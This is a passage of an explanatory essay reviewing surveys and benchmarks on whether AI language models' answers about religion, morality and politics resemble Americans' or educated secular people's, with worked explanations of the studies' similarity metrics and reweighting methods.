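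Grok's two positions are compatible because they come from different questions. The Economist's social scale concerns American political disputes such as affirmative action, which isn't among the map's questions, though abortion is. A reader of Why Evolution Is True commented that, in another chart from the article, Grok was liberal on abortion and same-sex marriage but conservative on gun control. If that is right, Grok's answer on abortion moved it towards the secular end of the map, and its answers about God, country, authority or children must have outweighed that.

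Grok therefore gave liberal answers on social questions without showing the rest of a secular outlook. GPT-4o-mini's answers to Nguyen and Ahmad showed a similar split.

Under the educated-secular hypothesis, models are both secular and liberal, but the evidence on abortion and same-sex marriage mainly tests whether they are liberal. A model whose answers accept abortion might still give answers that favour belief in God, so researchers have to ask about God separately.

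Gab, a right-wing social media platform, says it built its chatbot Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles". But in the Washington Post's test, according to The Decoder, Arya made left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, so its maker's stated religion evidently didn't predict its politics.

Grok's own politics are less settled than The Economist's result suggests:

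- Americans who judged the major models available by late summer 2025 rated Grok the most left-wing, according to Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*.
- In the Washington Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other major model, but it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones.
- IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) describes a study by the research group Convovo in which Grok 4.7 mostly recommended Republican candidates, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats 97 percent of the time.

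These results come from different versions of Grok and different tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict. A model's choice of candidate is also a poor guide to its moral views. *AI也有政黨傾向？*, by the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), explains that Convovo let the models search the web, asked them about each of 479 races three times, and counted only answers that named a Democrat or a Republican. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the races, so its preference for Republicans may have depended partly on what it found online. Still, The Economist's finding that Grok is as socially liberal as other models applies to the versions it tested by mid-2026 and may not hold for newer ones.

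### Does morality need God?

Models' answers on whether morality needs religion are harder to find than their answers on abortion. A natural place to look is GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,556 survey questions that Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic assembled for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Of these, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, which have asked people in many countries whether belief in God is necessary for morality, and 353 come from the World Values Survey.

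Durmus and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's models and found its default answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of the questions were about politics and particular countries, so this ranking is weak evidence about religion. It is also consistent with both hypotheses, since Americans and Europeans are both near the top.

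Their measure of similarity has an effect that anyone using it on religion should know about. Instead of comparing average answers, it compares the probability that the model gives to each option with the share of people who choose it:

similarity = 1 − √(½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M))

P stands for the model's probabilities, Q for the population's shares, and M for the average of the two. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly M describes P or Q. The square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when P and Q are identical. The study averages the similarity over all questions.

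Suppose a model always answers that belief in God is not necessary for morality. About nine in ten Swedes and just over two-thirds of Americans agree. Using base-2 logarithms, the model's similarity score would be about 0.77 with Swedes and 0.58 with Americans. Its answer is the majority view in both countries, so it would look more Swedish only because Swedes disagree less among themselves. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested was often this one-sided. When they asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of Americans chose it.

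The study's clearest result on religious morality concerns sex between unmarried adults. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 percent, compared with about 31 percent of Americans. Its most likely answer, at 67.3 percent, was "depends on the situation". The model was less likely than Americans to condemn such sex, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The question mentions only three answers (acceptable, unacceptable and not a moral issue), and "depends on the situation" appeared only in the list of options, so people who heard just the question would have had to think of it themselves. That answer also let a cautious assistant avoid taking sides, and when the model explained its choice, it added that it doesn't really make moral judgements.

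When the prompt asked how a Russian would answer, the probability of "morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9 percent, though only about 31 percent of Russians say this. The model's explanation cited Orthodox Christianity and traditional family values. It reflected an assumption that people in a country with a conservative reputation mostly follow their church's teaching on sex, which greatly overestimated the influence of religious tradition on their morals. Daryani and colleagues found that newer models estimate national opinion much better, but they tested only the cultural map's ten questions.

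Published studies of newer models don't seem to report answers to Pew's question about God and morality separately. This matters less than it may appear, because both hypotheses predict the answer that belief in God is not necessary to be moral. That answer also isn't a reliable sign of a secular population. Pew Research Center found that 80 percent of Poles give it, a larger share than of Americans, although the two nations are about equally likely to call religion important in daily life. Only the opposite answer from a current model would be informative, because it would be hard to reconcile with the educated-secular hypothesis.

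A question about headscarf bans could help to separate secular Americans from at least some secular Europeans, which questions about abortion and the basis of morality mostly fail to do. In another GlobalOpinionQA answer, the model said that banning Muslim women from wearing headscarves in public places, including schools, was a bad idea because the state should respect freedom of religion and let women wear what they choose. Secular people disagree about this. France bans conspicuous religious symbols in state schools in the name of secularism, while many American liberals would regard such a ban as an attack on religious liberty. The model's reasoning sounds more like that of the American liberals than that of a French secularist. However, this is a single answer from a model released by 2023, and a devout American might give it too.

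## Do models bring up religion when people ask for advice?

People are more likely to ask a chatbot how to save a marriage, or how to comfort a colleague whose son has died, than to ask it to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10. Many Americans would mention prayer or a pastor in reply, so a model that never does might seem to have a secular outlook, but it might just be answering as a tactful professional would.

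Wingate and colleagues built a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, to measure how often models leave religion out when people ask for advice. They call this tendency "omissive bias".

### How 343 questions became 150

Most of the questions came from WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations between ChatGPT and its users. Software extracted about 1.2 million possible questions, one language model cut these to about 4,500, and another to about 1,100. The researchers picked 205 of these by hand and added 138 from religious contributors: 60 from Latter-day Saint materials, 28 from a group of Jewish technologists, 26 from the University of Notre Dame (Catholic), and 24 from Baylor University (Baptist).

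The questions weren't supposed to mention religion, but they aren't a fair sample of requests for advice, because the researchers told the filtering models to keep a question only if a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. A low score therefore shows that models leave religion out where the researchers thought it belonged. It doesn't measure how often they leave it out of advice in general.

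Next, 1,125 American adults rated ten questions each, so most questions got 32 or 33 ratings. The raters said whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average was about 3 ("maybe") and varied little between categories.

The final benchmark contains only the 150 questions with the largest gap between what people expected and what models did. Twenty-seven models answered each question once, with no system prompt, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers. Any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader earned full credit. The average score was 0.084, so religion came up in about one answer in twelve. Most models scored close to 0.1, but Grok 4.20 mentioned religion more often.

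Across all 343 questions, people's expectations and the models' behaviour had a correlation of 0.257, which means they shared about 7 percent of their variation (0.257 squared). Knowing how strongly people expect religion in an answer therefore barely helps to predict whether models will mention it. The correlation is low partly because most questions had average ratings close to "maybe". With so little difference between the ratings, even a model guided by people's expectations would have had a modest correlation.

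### Advice after a bad year

In one question, a user who has made a lot of mistakes in the past year asks what to do. On a yes-or-no version of the scale, 63 percent of raters expected the answer to mention religion. The models averaged 0.04, which is consistent with one of the 27 mentioning it.

In the answer that Wingate and colleagues print, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 advised the user to write down the mistakes and sort them into those that could still be fixed, those that called for an apology and those that nothing could change. It added that in a good apology, you name what you did, make no excuses and explain what you will do differently. The researchers object that the answer leaves out confession, repentance and absolution, and that many people who ask this want moral restoration more than a productivity framework.

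The judge gave the answer zero, but the answer's last line suggests that a user with overwhelming shame might talk to a "therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". A spiritual advisor is arguably a religious leader, and the judge's instructions gave credit for a passing mention in a list of options. If the judge missed other mentions like this one, 0.084 is slightly too low. The judge could also have scored some answers too high, because the paper counts meditation as a religious practice, and many secular therapists recommend it.

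The advice is also closer to religious teaching than a score of zero would indicate. Admitting a wrong, apologising and resolving to change are much of what a priest would recommend, apart from the reference to God. The benchmark counts only explicit references to religion, and the researchers acknowledge that a model's advice may agree with religious values without naming a religion.

In another question, a user asks how old the universe is. 65 percent of raters expected religion to come up, but no model mentioned it. GPT-5.4 answered that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old. A devout astronomer would probably have said the same, so we can't infer anything about a model's outlook from its leaving religion out of that answer.

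### How wide is the gap?

Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) gives results by topic, apparently for 14 of the models:

| Topic | People expected religion (%) | Models mentioned it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59 | 16 |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55 | 10 |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45 | 5 |

The method of choosing the questions made these gaps wider. Suppose that people expected religion in half the answers to every question, and that models mentioned it in 5 percent of answers to 150 questions and 35 percent of answers to the other 193. Over all 343 questions, models would mention religion 22 percent of the time, a gap of 28 points. A benchmark of only the 150 worst questions would show a gap of 45 points.

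Luck adds to the effect. With only about 32 raters per question, a true figure of 50 percent could easily be measured as 40 or 60. Choosing the questions with the largest mismatches favours those where the raters' figure was high by chance, so a new survey on the same 150 questions would probably find lower expectations.

None of this explains away the models' silence. They rarely mentioned religion in their answers to the full set either.

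The table also compares two different things, what people expect and what models do, as Wingate and colleagues point out. The survey told raters to imagine questions that come up "between two ordinary people". An American may expect a friend to mention God after a funeral without expecting it from a chatbot or a doctor. The survey also introduced the items as "ethical, moral or religious questions", which probably made raters think of religion before they started. That may be why so many expected religion in an answer about the age of the universe.

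All the raters were American, so there is no European baseline. The national-American hypothesis predicts that models will mention religion about as often as Americans do, and the benchmark suggests that they don't. The educated-secular hypothesis would need evidence that secular graduates in America and Europe give advice like the models'. The nearest evidence is that nonreligious raters still gave religion moderate scores. If those scores reflect how nonreligious Americans talk, the models mention religion less than secular Americans do, which would suggest a cause specific to chatbots. But nonreligious Americans may expect religion in an answer only because they live among people who talk about it, and Swedes might expect it much less.

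### Critics of the consortium

Wingate leads research for the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, which brings together Brigham Young University (BYU), Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva University. According to Sinai and Synapses, which interviewed Wingate on its podcast, the idea came from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which also runs BYU. BYU Magazine's *Gerrit W. Gong Announces AI Group to Address Religious Bias* (2026) reports that one of the church's apostles announced the consortium. Of the benchmark's 150 questions, 26 come from Latter-day Saint materials and 15 from all the other religious contributors combined.

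The podcast's host, DZ Kalman, objected that the consortium treats religions as "special interests" seeking better treatment, when religions could be speaking for humanity as a whole. Kalman also asked whether people should take such questions to AI at all. The Wild Hunt's *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions* (2026) ends with the same doubt. It also criticizes the researchers for choosing questions where they thought religion was relevant, surveying only Americans, and measuring what people expect to hear rather than whether mentioning religion makes advice better. It adds that the study didn't examine how models treat Pagan, Indigenous and other non-Abrahamic traditions.

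A blogger at Roll to Disbelieve (2026) says religious leaders who complain about AI's "secular bias" are trying to protect their own authority. Whether or not this is fair, the researchers' motives could have affected which questions they chose, which is the benchmark's weakest point. Their motives don't affect how often GPT-5.4 mentions prayer in its answers.

A BYU headline also went further than the research, saying that all major AI models "ignore faith, religion in responses". In the paper, the researchers write that models underrepresent religion, and they decline to interpret this as hostility.

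### Silence is not unbelief

A model can leave God out of its advice on grief without denying that God exists. A believer might give the same advice, and an atheist might suggest that a grieving Catholic talk to a priest. To learn whether a model favours unbelief, researchers have to ask it to choose between belief and unbelief.

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, from some of the same researchers, comes close to doing that. A simulated user had belonged to one religion all their life, now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. Each model got 182 questions, one for every possible switch, in either direction, between two of the 14 positions, which include atheism and agnosticism. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). On a sample of 28 answers, its ratings agreed closely with those of six people.

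On average, the odds that models would support a user joining were 17 percent lower for atheism than for Catholicism, and the odds that they would support a user leaving were 103 percent higher. For example, if models had supported half of the users who wanted to leave Catholicism, they would have supported about two-thirds of those who wanted to leave atheism. Models that favoured unbelief would be expected to show the opposite pattern.

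This doesn't mean that models discourage people from becoming atheists. They tended to support users both in joining and in leaving atheism and agnosticism. The study's measure of preference is:

preference = average rating for joining − average rating for leaving

Suppose the answers average 4.6 for joining atheism and 5.4 for leaving it. Both averages are above the neutral 4, so the models encourage both moves, but the preference score is 4.6 − 5.4 = −0.8, which counts as disfavouring atheism. Catholicism scored well because models supported joining it and were neutral about leaving.

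The difference between encouraging a move and preferring it has caused confusion. Christianity Daily's *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism* (2026) contradicts the paper, which lists agnosticism among the three least preferred positions. Each could be right by its own measure, since counting encouraging answers to people who want to become agnostics would make agnosticism look popular. On the podcast, Kalman also thought atheism had done fairly well, but Wingate replied that it was second worst, ahead of only the Jehovah's Witnesses.

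These results are some evidence against the view that models promote a secular outlook, since a secular liberal might be expected to support a Catholic's move to atheism at least as warmly as an atheist's move to Catholicism. They aren't good evidence that models answer like Americans either, because a tilt against atheism would not be peculiarly American. Macquarie University's *New research shows religion lingers among nonbelievers in largely secular societies* describes a survey of more than 3,500 people in eight countries, including Sweden, the Netherlands and Britain, which found an intuitive preference for religious belief over atheism, even among atheists.

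The tilt may also come mostly from caution about social consequences. Someone who leaves a lifelong faith may lose friends, family ties and a community, while a lifelong atheist who joins a church may gain them. A cautious adviser could treat the two differently without having any view on religion, and the researchers list commitment and family influence as possible causes.

Grok 4.20 shows most clearly that a model can talk about religion without favouring it. It mentioned religion most often in the advice benchmark, but in the conversion study it favoured joining atheism and agnosticism over leaving them. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned the other way.

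Advice that leaves out religion can still have a secular effect. In *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026), the sociologist of religion Christopher Helland argues that "there is no neutral activity online when it comes to AI". If millions of people get advice that never mentions a congregation, fewer may think of turning to one. That is a reason to care about what models leave out, but it isn't evidence about the values behind the omission. Asking models directly, as Guan did, gives better evidence that they doubt religious claims.

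### What Americans, French people and Italians prefer

Models might leave religion out because their users want them to. The survey by Zhang and colleagues bears on this because it asked people which replies they preferred, not what they believed. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples. Each person saw 20 of the 60 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. The researchers prepared three of the replies, one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced between the two. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote the fourth without special instructions.

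On the traditional–secular axis, a secular choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. Most French people and Italians, like most Americans, averaged close to 0.5. The main analysis doesn't rank the three countries, so we can't tell from it whether the French want more secular replies than Americans do. But the models' English replies were more secular than the typical person's choices in all three countries. About 59 percent of people scored lower than every model on at least one of the cultural map's two axes.

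On this evidence, the models resemble a group found in both the United States and France that is more secular than the typical person in either country. This fits the educated-secular hypothesis better than the national-American one, though weaknesses in the survey probably exaggerate the difference.

Someone choosing at random among the three prepared replies would also score 0.5, and people who chose by length or tone rather than values would score near the middle too. The main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's own reply. Llama's replies tend to be secular, so this probably removed some choices by people who were happy with a secular answer. The researchers classified each model's reply by comparing it with the balanced one, so a reply only slightly more secular than that could get the same score as an emphatically secular one.

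The models also leaned towards secular and self-expressive values in French and Italian, but less strongly than in English. If they were adapting to each language's speakers, their French replies should have been more secular than their English ones, since the French are much less likely than Americans to believe in God.

Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues published with the survey, could let researchers compare countries directly. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Participants again chose among four replies, and they explained their choice in 44 percent of the comparisons. Researchers could pick out the replies that mention faith and check whether Americans choose them more often than French people and Italians do, and whether they give religious reasons.

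### Is silence a professional habit?

Someone who thinks models answer like Americans can reply that the benchmark compared them with the wrong group of Americans. If American counsellors and schools also avoid raising religion, models that don't bring it up could be following an American norm.

American institutions do have rules of this kind. The Supreme Court ruled in 1962 that public schools may not sponsor prayer, and the American Counseling Association's code of ethics tells counsellors not to impose their own values on clients. But neither rule forbids mentioning religion. A counsellor can still ask a widow whether she belongs to a church. Religion is also common in American public life. Congress opens its sessions with prayer, and the armed forces employ chaplains. An American who asks for help with drinking will probably hear about Alcoholics Anonymous, whose twelve steps refer to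 God.

Rules are also weak evidence of what professionals do in practice. Wingate and colleagues didn't put their questions to counsellors or teachers, so we can't compare the models' rate of one answer in twelve with a professional's. If American counsellors mentioned religion just as rarely, we could infer little about the models' values from the gap in the benchmark. If they mentioned it in half their answers, professional habit would be a poor explanation for how rarely the models do.

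Professional norms against bringing up religion exist outside the United States too. French public servants must keep their religious views out of their work, so a school counsellor in Lyon has at least as much reason as one in Ohio to avoid mentioning prayer. A model that copied professionals from either country would leave religion out of its advice, so the omission wouldn't help us choose between the two hypotheses.

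There is better evidence that models, like professionals, take up religion once the user does. In the conversion study, Llama 4 Maverick told a lifelong Catholic who felt drawn to agnosticism to explore the doubts through prayer, scripture and talks with spiritual leaders. Graham and Noble (2026) found something similar in *Benchmark Chrétien de l’IA 2026*, which tested 46 models for an evangelical organisation. By default, the models answered basic questions of theology and ethics with a range of views, which Graham and Noble consider unhelpful. Adding "according to Christianity" to the ethical questions changed the scores significantly. A counsellor who waits for the client to mention God would behave in much the same way, but a polite secular person would too.

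Professional habit also predicts that models will be most reticent about religion when people ask about personal troubles, and more willing to discuss it in abstract questions about death or truth. Wingate and colleagues report this pattern in their summary and discussion. But in their results section, models score relatively high on grief and low on personal ethics and on meaning and purpose, and the figures in Axios agree with that. The two passages use different category names, so one may describe all 343 questions and the other only the final 150. Selecting for mismatch would have removed many of the abstract questions in which models did mention religion. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the full set is the better guide and supports professional habit.

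Professional habit also doesn't explain some of the behaviour in the conversion study well. A neutral adviser would treat requests to join different faiths alike, or at least avoid judging their teachings. When a lifelong Jew felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned that the group had a "well-documented history of failed prophecies". A counsellor might reasonably mention the risk of losing contact with family, but a counsellor at an American public school who told a pupil about failed prophecies could expect a complaint.

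## Which people do models resemble when country, education and religion are compared together?

A language model's answers can be closer to one country's average than to another's just because the first country has a larger share of secular graduates. Suppose that secular graduates in every country rate abortion 8 out of 10 and everyone else rates it 4. If secular graduates make up 40 percent of Swedes and 10 percent of Bulgarians, the national averages will be 5.6 and 4.4. A model that answers 8 will be closer to Sweden's average, although it matches the secular graduates of both countries exactly.

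To tell whether a model resembles people of a particular nationality or educated secular people in general, researchers have to compare it with groups inside each country. National averages can't show this because countries contain different mixes of people, and similar people in different countries may also disagree. If only education and religion matter, a secular graduate in Sofia should be as close to the model as one in Stockholm. Swedish churchgoers and atheists should be equally close to it if only nationality matters.

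### Sixty groups of Americans

The best-known comparison of models with groups of people covers only Americans, and its models are long out of date. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew polls of 2017 to 2021, on subjects from guns to privacy. They compared the models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans, such as postgraduates, Republicans and atheists.

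The models answered without a persona. The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each option and compared these probabilities with the percentages of a group who had chosen each one. Their alignment score is of the kind that Czolgowski and Iyasele describe, based on how far the model's answers would have to move to match the group's. For each question:

similarity = 1 − W ÷ (N − 1)

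W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average number of steps the answers would have to move for one set to match the other, and N is the number of options. Suppose 40 percent of a group choose the first of four options, 30 percent the second, 20 percent the third and 10 percent the fourth, while a model always chooses the first. To match the group, 30 percent of the model's answers would have to move one step, 20 percent two steps and 10 percent three steps. W is then 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1, and the similarity, 1 − W/(N − 1), is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

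A model that gave all four options equal probability would favour no option, but it would score 0.83 with the same group, higher than a model that always gave the group's most common answer. This benefits base models, because their probabilities are usually more spread out. The tuned model text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, typically gave one option a probability above 99 percent.

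The table shows how similar six of the models were to Protestants and atheists:

| Model | Protestants | Atheists | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (OpenAI, base) | 0.787 | 0.759 | Protestants, by 0.028 |
| text-davinci-001 (OpenAI, tuned) | 0.712 | 0.706 | Protestants, by 0.006 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI, tuned) | 0.755 | 0.765 | Atheists, by 0.010 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, tuned) | 0.694 | 0.713 | Atheists, by 0.019 |
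| j1-grande (AI21, base) | 0.811 | 0.772 | Protestants, by 0.039 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, tuned) | 0.797 | 0.770 | Protestants, by 0.027 |

The base model, davinci, was more similar to Protestants than to atheists, while the tuned model, text-davinci-003, was more similar to atheists. But text-davinci-003 was less similar to both groups than davinci was, by 0.046 for atheists and 0.093 for Protestants. Its one-sided answers probably explain much of the general drop, though not why the drop was twice as large for Protestants.

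A gap of 0.019 is small, equivalent to moving about 6 percent of the answers by one step on a question with four options. Other traits mattered more for text-davinci-003. It was 0.032 closer to postgraduates than to people who hadn't finished high school, and 0.060 closer to liberals than to very conservative people. Attendance at religious services made little difference. The model's similarity score was 0.689 with people who attend more than once a week, 0.700 with those who never attend, and highest, at 0.705, with those who attend a few times a year. A model that reflected secular people should have been closest to those who never attend.

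The reversal remained when Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answer options. Davinci was still closer to Protestants, and text-davinci-003's gap in favour of atheists grew to 0.030. Post-training may have caused the reversal at OpenAI, but text-davinci-003 descends from a different base model, so comparing it with davinci doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. AI21's tuned model remained closer to Protestants, so post-training evidently didn't have the same effect everywhere.

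Only about a dozen of the 1,498 questions concern religion, so the table mostly shows whether models give the same answers as atheists on other subjects, such as guns, jobs and data privacy. On religion, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 answered more like conservatives, although they resembled educated liberals on most subjects. This is evidence against the educated-secular hypothesis, which predicts secular answers on religion, but it is weak because it comes from about a dozen questions and two old models.

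The study also compares groups by one trait at a time. American atheists are more likely than Protestants to be liberal, so a model's answers could resemble those of atheists because of politics rather than religion.

### Fifty thousand Europeans

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared much newer models with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They took the human answers from the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey, partly because models may have memorised the World Values Survey. The data included each respondent's country and 15 social characteristics, such as education, income, occupation, religious denomination and how religious the person was.

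The ten models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, and included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. The ten include one Mistral model twice, at two levels of reasoning effort. Each model answered every question 20 times in English, with no system prompt, and the researchers used its most common answer.

The 47 selected questions cover subjects such as trust in other people, climate change, income inequality, gender equality and homosexuality. One is about whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn, which is similar to two of the items used to construct the traditional–secular axis. None is about God, prayer or abortion. As in the American study, religion is mainly a characteristic of the respondents rather than the subject of the questions.

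For each person and each question, the similarity to a model is:

similarity = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of options

If a person answers 2 on a five-point scale and the model answers 4, the similarity is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. A person's alignment score is the average similarity over the questions that every model answered, and a group's score is the average of its members' scores.

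Because this formula divides by the number of options instead of the largest possible difference, the score never reaches zero. On a five-point scale, even people at the opposite end from the model score 0.2. A model that always chose the middle of that scale would score at least 0.6 with everybody. That may be why Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which often choose the middle, had the two highest overall scores, at 0.745 and 0.708.

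A model's overall score is therefore a poor measure of how European its answers are. Wightman and colleagues instead measured how far each group was above or below each model's average, and averaged these differences over the ten models. They also calculated scores for an imaginary model that always chose the middle, and these didn't reproduce the main results.

The table gives some of the gaps they found, and what each would amount to on a five-point question:

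| Groups | Gap in score | Steps on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.0896 | 0.45 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| People who feel best and worst off on their household income | 0.0385 | 0.19 |
| Women and men | 0.0095 | 0.05 |

Scores rose with education, with a noticeable jump between master's degrees and doctorates. Religious people scored lower than non-religious people. The educated-secular hypothesis predicts both results. The pattern was similar across companies, so it doesn't seem to require an American maker.

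Other results fit less well. People living on farms or in the countryside scored 0.0145 above average, higher than people in cities, suburbs or villages. This is hard to reconcile with Berger's subculture of professors, journalists and judges, because few of them live on farms. People who spend the least time on the internet also scored above average, as did those who spend the most.

The result for Protestants is more surprising. Wightman and colleagues found a wider gap between Protestants and Muslims than between any other groups they compared on a social characteristic. Because "no religion" was one of the categories, Protestants apparently scored at least as high as people without a religion. In the American study, by contrast, text-davinci-003 was closer to atheists than to Protestants.

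These results don't necessarily conflict, because "Protestant" covers very different people. Many American Protestants are evangelicals, while a European Protestant may well be a Swede or a Finn who belongs to the Lutheran church but rarely attends. Most religious Swedes say morality doesn't require belief in God. Protestants may score well mainly because so many live in northern Europe, and Eastern Orthodox Christians may score badly because so many live in the Balkans.

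### Does the mix of people explain the gap between countries?

In the opening example, Sweden and Bulgaria differed only in how many secular graduates they had. Wightman and colleagues reweighted respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of people, to test whether the real gaps have a similar cause.

The method is simple with one characteristic. Suppose 20 percent of a country's people are graduates, compared with 40 percent in the survey as a whole. The researcher counts each graduate in that country twice and each non-graduate 0.75 times. If graduates average 0.70 and everyone else 0.60, the country's score rises from 0.62 to 0.64, the score it would have if 40 percent of its people were graduates.

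With 15 characteristics, there are too many combinations to do this directly, so the researchers trained a statistical model to estimate how likely a person with given characteristics was to live in each country. They then weighted each respondent by one divided by the estimated probability for the country where that person actually lived. This method, called inverse propensity weighting, gives more weight to people who are unusual for their country, such as a highly educated atheist in a country with few of them.

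Reweighting hardly brought the countries' averages closer together, so the mix of people in each country explains little of the gaps between them. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. The largest proportional fall was for Mistral Large, from 0.0168 to 0.0143, or about 15 percent. For six of the ten models, the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

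Reweighting works only for characteristics that the researchers measured, and only if each country's sample includes enough people of every kind. It worked least well for denomination, because weighting cannot make the Greek sample as Protestant as Europe overall if it includes hardly any Protestants. Reweighting would also have given a few very unusual people enormous weights, so the researchers limited the weights for 4.6 percent of respondents. Israel's score changed noticeably depending on how they did this.

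Religion could therefore account for some of the remaining gap, but denomination alone can't account for all of it. Even if every Swede were Protestant and every Bulgarian Muslim, the gap between those denominations (0.051) would be little more than half the gap between the countries (0.0896).

### How much do country and class each explain?

Comparing the highest and lowest groups exaggerates the importance of country. With 30 countries, the extremes will usually be further apart than with two sexes or a handful of income groups, even if country matters no more than sex or income. A fairer method is to measure how well each characteristic predicts an individual's alignment score.

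Wightman and colleagues measured this with R², the share of the variation in scores that a prediction accounts for. It is 0 if the prediction is no better than predicting the average score for everyone, and 1 if it is perfect. They fitted their predictions to nine-tenths of the respondents, tested them on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had been used for testing.

Country alone explained 7.3 percent of the variation for Mistral Large, 27.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15 and 22 percent for the other models. For every model, country explained about as much as all 15 social characteristics together, or more. Country and social characteristics combined explained between 27.8 percent (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8 percent (Claude Opus 4.7).

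Country and social characteristics therefore each add information that the other lacks. If a person's country mattered only because it hinted at their education and religion, adding it to the social characteristics would have improved the predictions very little. The two do overlap, though. From the 15 social characteristics alone, the researchers' statistical model predicted a person's country correctly 35 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for a random guess among 30 countries. Some of what the social characteristics appear to explain may therefore be the effect of country.

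The researchers also tried a method that lets the effect of one characteristic depend on another, so that education could, for example, matter a great deal in Sweden but not in Bulgaria. For most models, this method predicted scores only slightly better than adding up the separate effects of each characteristic. Being a graduate seems to bring a Bulgarian closer to the models by about as much as it does a Swede, though Bulgarians are further from the models to begin with.

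People who are both educated and secular should resemble the models more than people with only one of those traits, but there is little sign that having both adds more than the two traits' separate effects. Berger described a subculture of such people with its own shared outlook, and if models had picked up that outlook, we might expect the combination to have an extra effect.

In this survey, country matters about as much as all the social characteristics combined. This counts against a purely class-based version of the educated-secular hypothesis, under which country should hardly matter among people with similar education, income and religion. The models' answers are better described as those of educated, less religious people, especially in Scandinavia and central Europe.

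Nationality alone doesn't explain alignment either, since education, income and religion are associated with large differences in alignment, and their effects are similar across Europe. But Sweden and Bulgaria are the extreme cases, and a defender of the class-based explanation could say it was only meant to apply to Western countries. To answer that, we would need the scores of secular graduates in countries such as Sweden, France and the Netherlands, which Wightman and colleagues don't report.

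### Abstract values give a different result

How much country matters also depends on the questions. Twenty-one of the 47 come from a psychological survey, the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each describes an imaginary person, such as someone who wants to be rich, someone who likes surprises or someone who thinks people should always follow rules. Respondents say how much that person is like them.

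On these 21 questions, country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, in absolute terms and compared with the social characteristics. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country explained much more than the social characteristics.

Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to questions about current issues may reflect a country's political climate and media. Trust may be an example. A secular professor in Sofia may share a Swedish professor's ideals but still think, perhaps correctly, that most strangers would take advantage of her. A model that answers that most people can be trusted will look more Swedish than Bulgarian, though the question has nothing to do with being secular.

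The abstract questions therefore fit the class-based hypothesis better. But they are first-person questions, such as whether the respondent resembles someone who enjoys spoiling themselves, and it isn't clear what a model's answer to them means. The questions about trust, climate change and equality are easier for a model to answer literally, and country matters more there. Neither set of questions tests religious belief.

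### Why do religious Europeans score lower?

Disagreement with the models on only a few subjects might explain why religious people score lower. Three of the 47 questions concern homosexuality and eight concern relations between men and women, including whether gay couples should be able to adopt and whether companies should be fined for paying women less. Wightman and colleagues write that most models either refuse such questions or answer in favour of equal rights, and that this may explain the result for religion.

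Differences on a small number of questions would be enough to produce a gap almost as large as the one between Protestants and Muslims. Suppose that religious people were one step further from the models than secular people on eight five-point questions out of 40, and no further away on the other 32. Each of the eight would lower their similarity by 0.2, so their average score would be 0.2 × 8 ÷ 40, or 0.04, lower.

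If this is the explanation, the religious gap shows only that models are liberal about sex and gender. A church member who supports gay adoption would score higher than an atheist who opposes it. Recalculating the gap without those 11 questions would show how much of it remains. The lower score for men could have the same cause, since several of the questions are about how women behave and what they are owed.

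The alignment score also doesn't measure the direction of a disagreement. Someone two steps more conservative than a model gets the same score as someone two steps more liberal. We can guess that religious Bulgarians score badly because they are more traditional than the models, but they would get the same score if they were less traditional by the same amount.

### Comparisons that include Americans

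The European Social Survey doesn't cover the United States, so these results can't show whether models are closer to Swedes than to Americans. Two other studies include both groups, but they compare models only with national averages.

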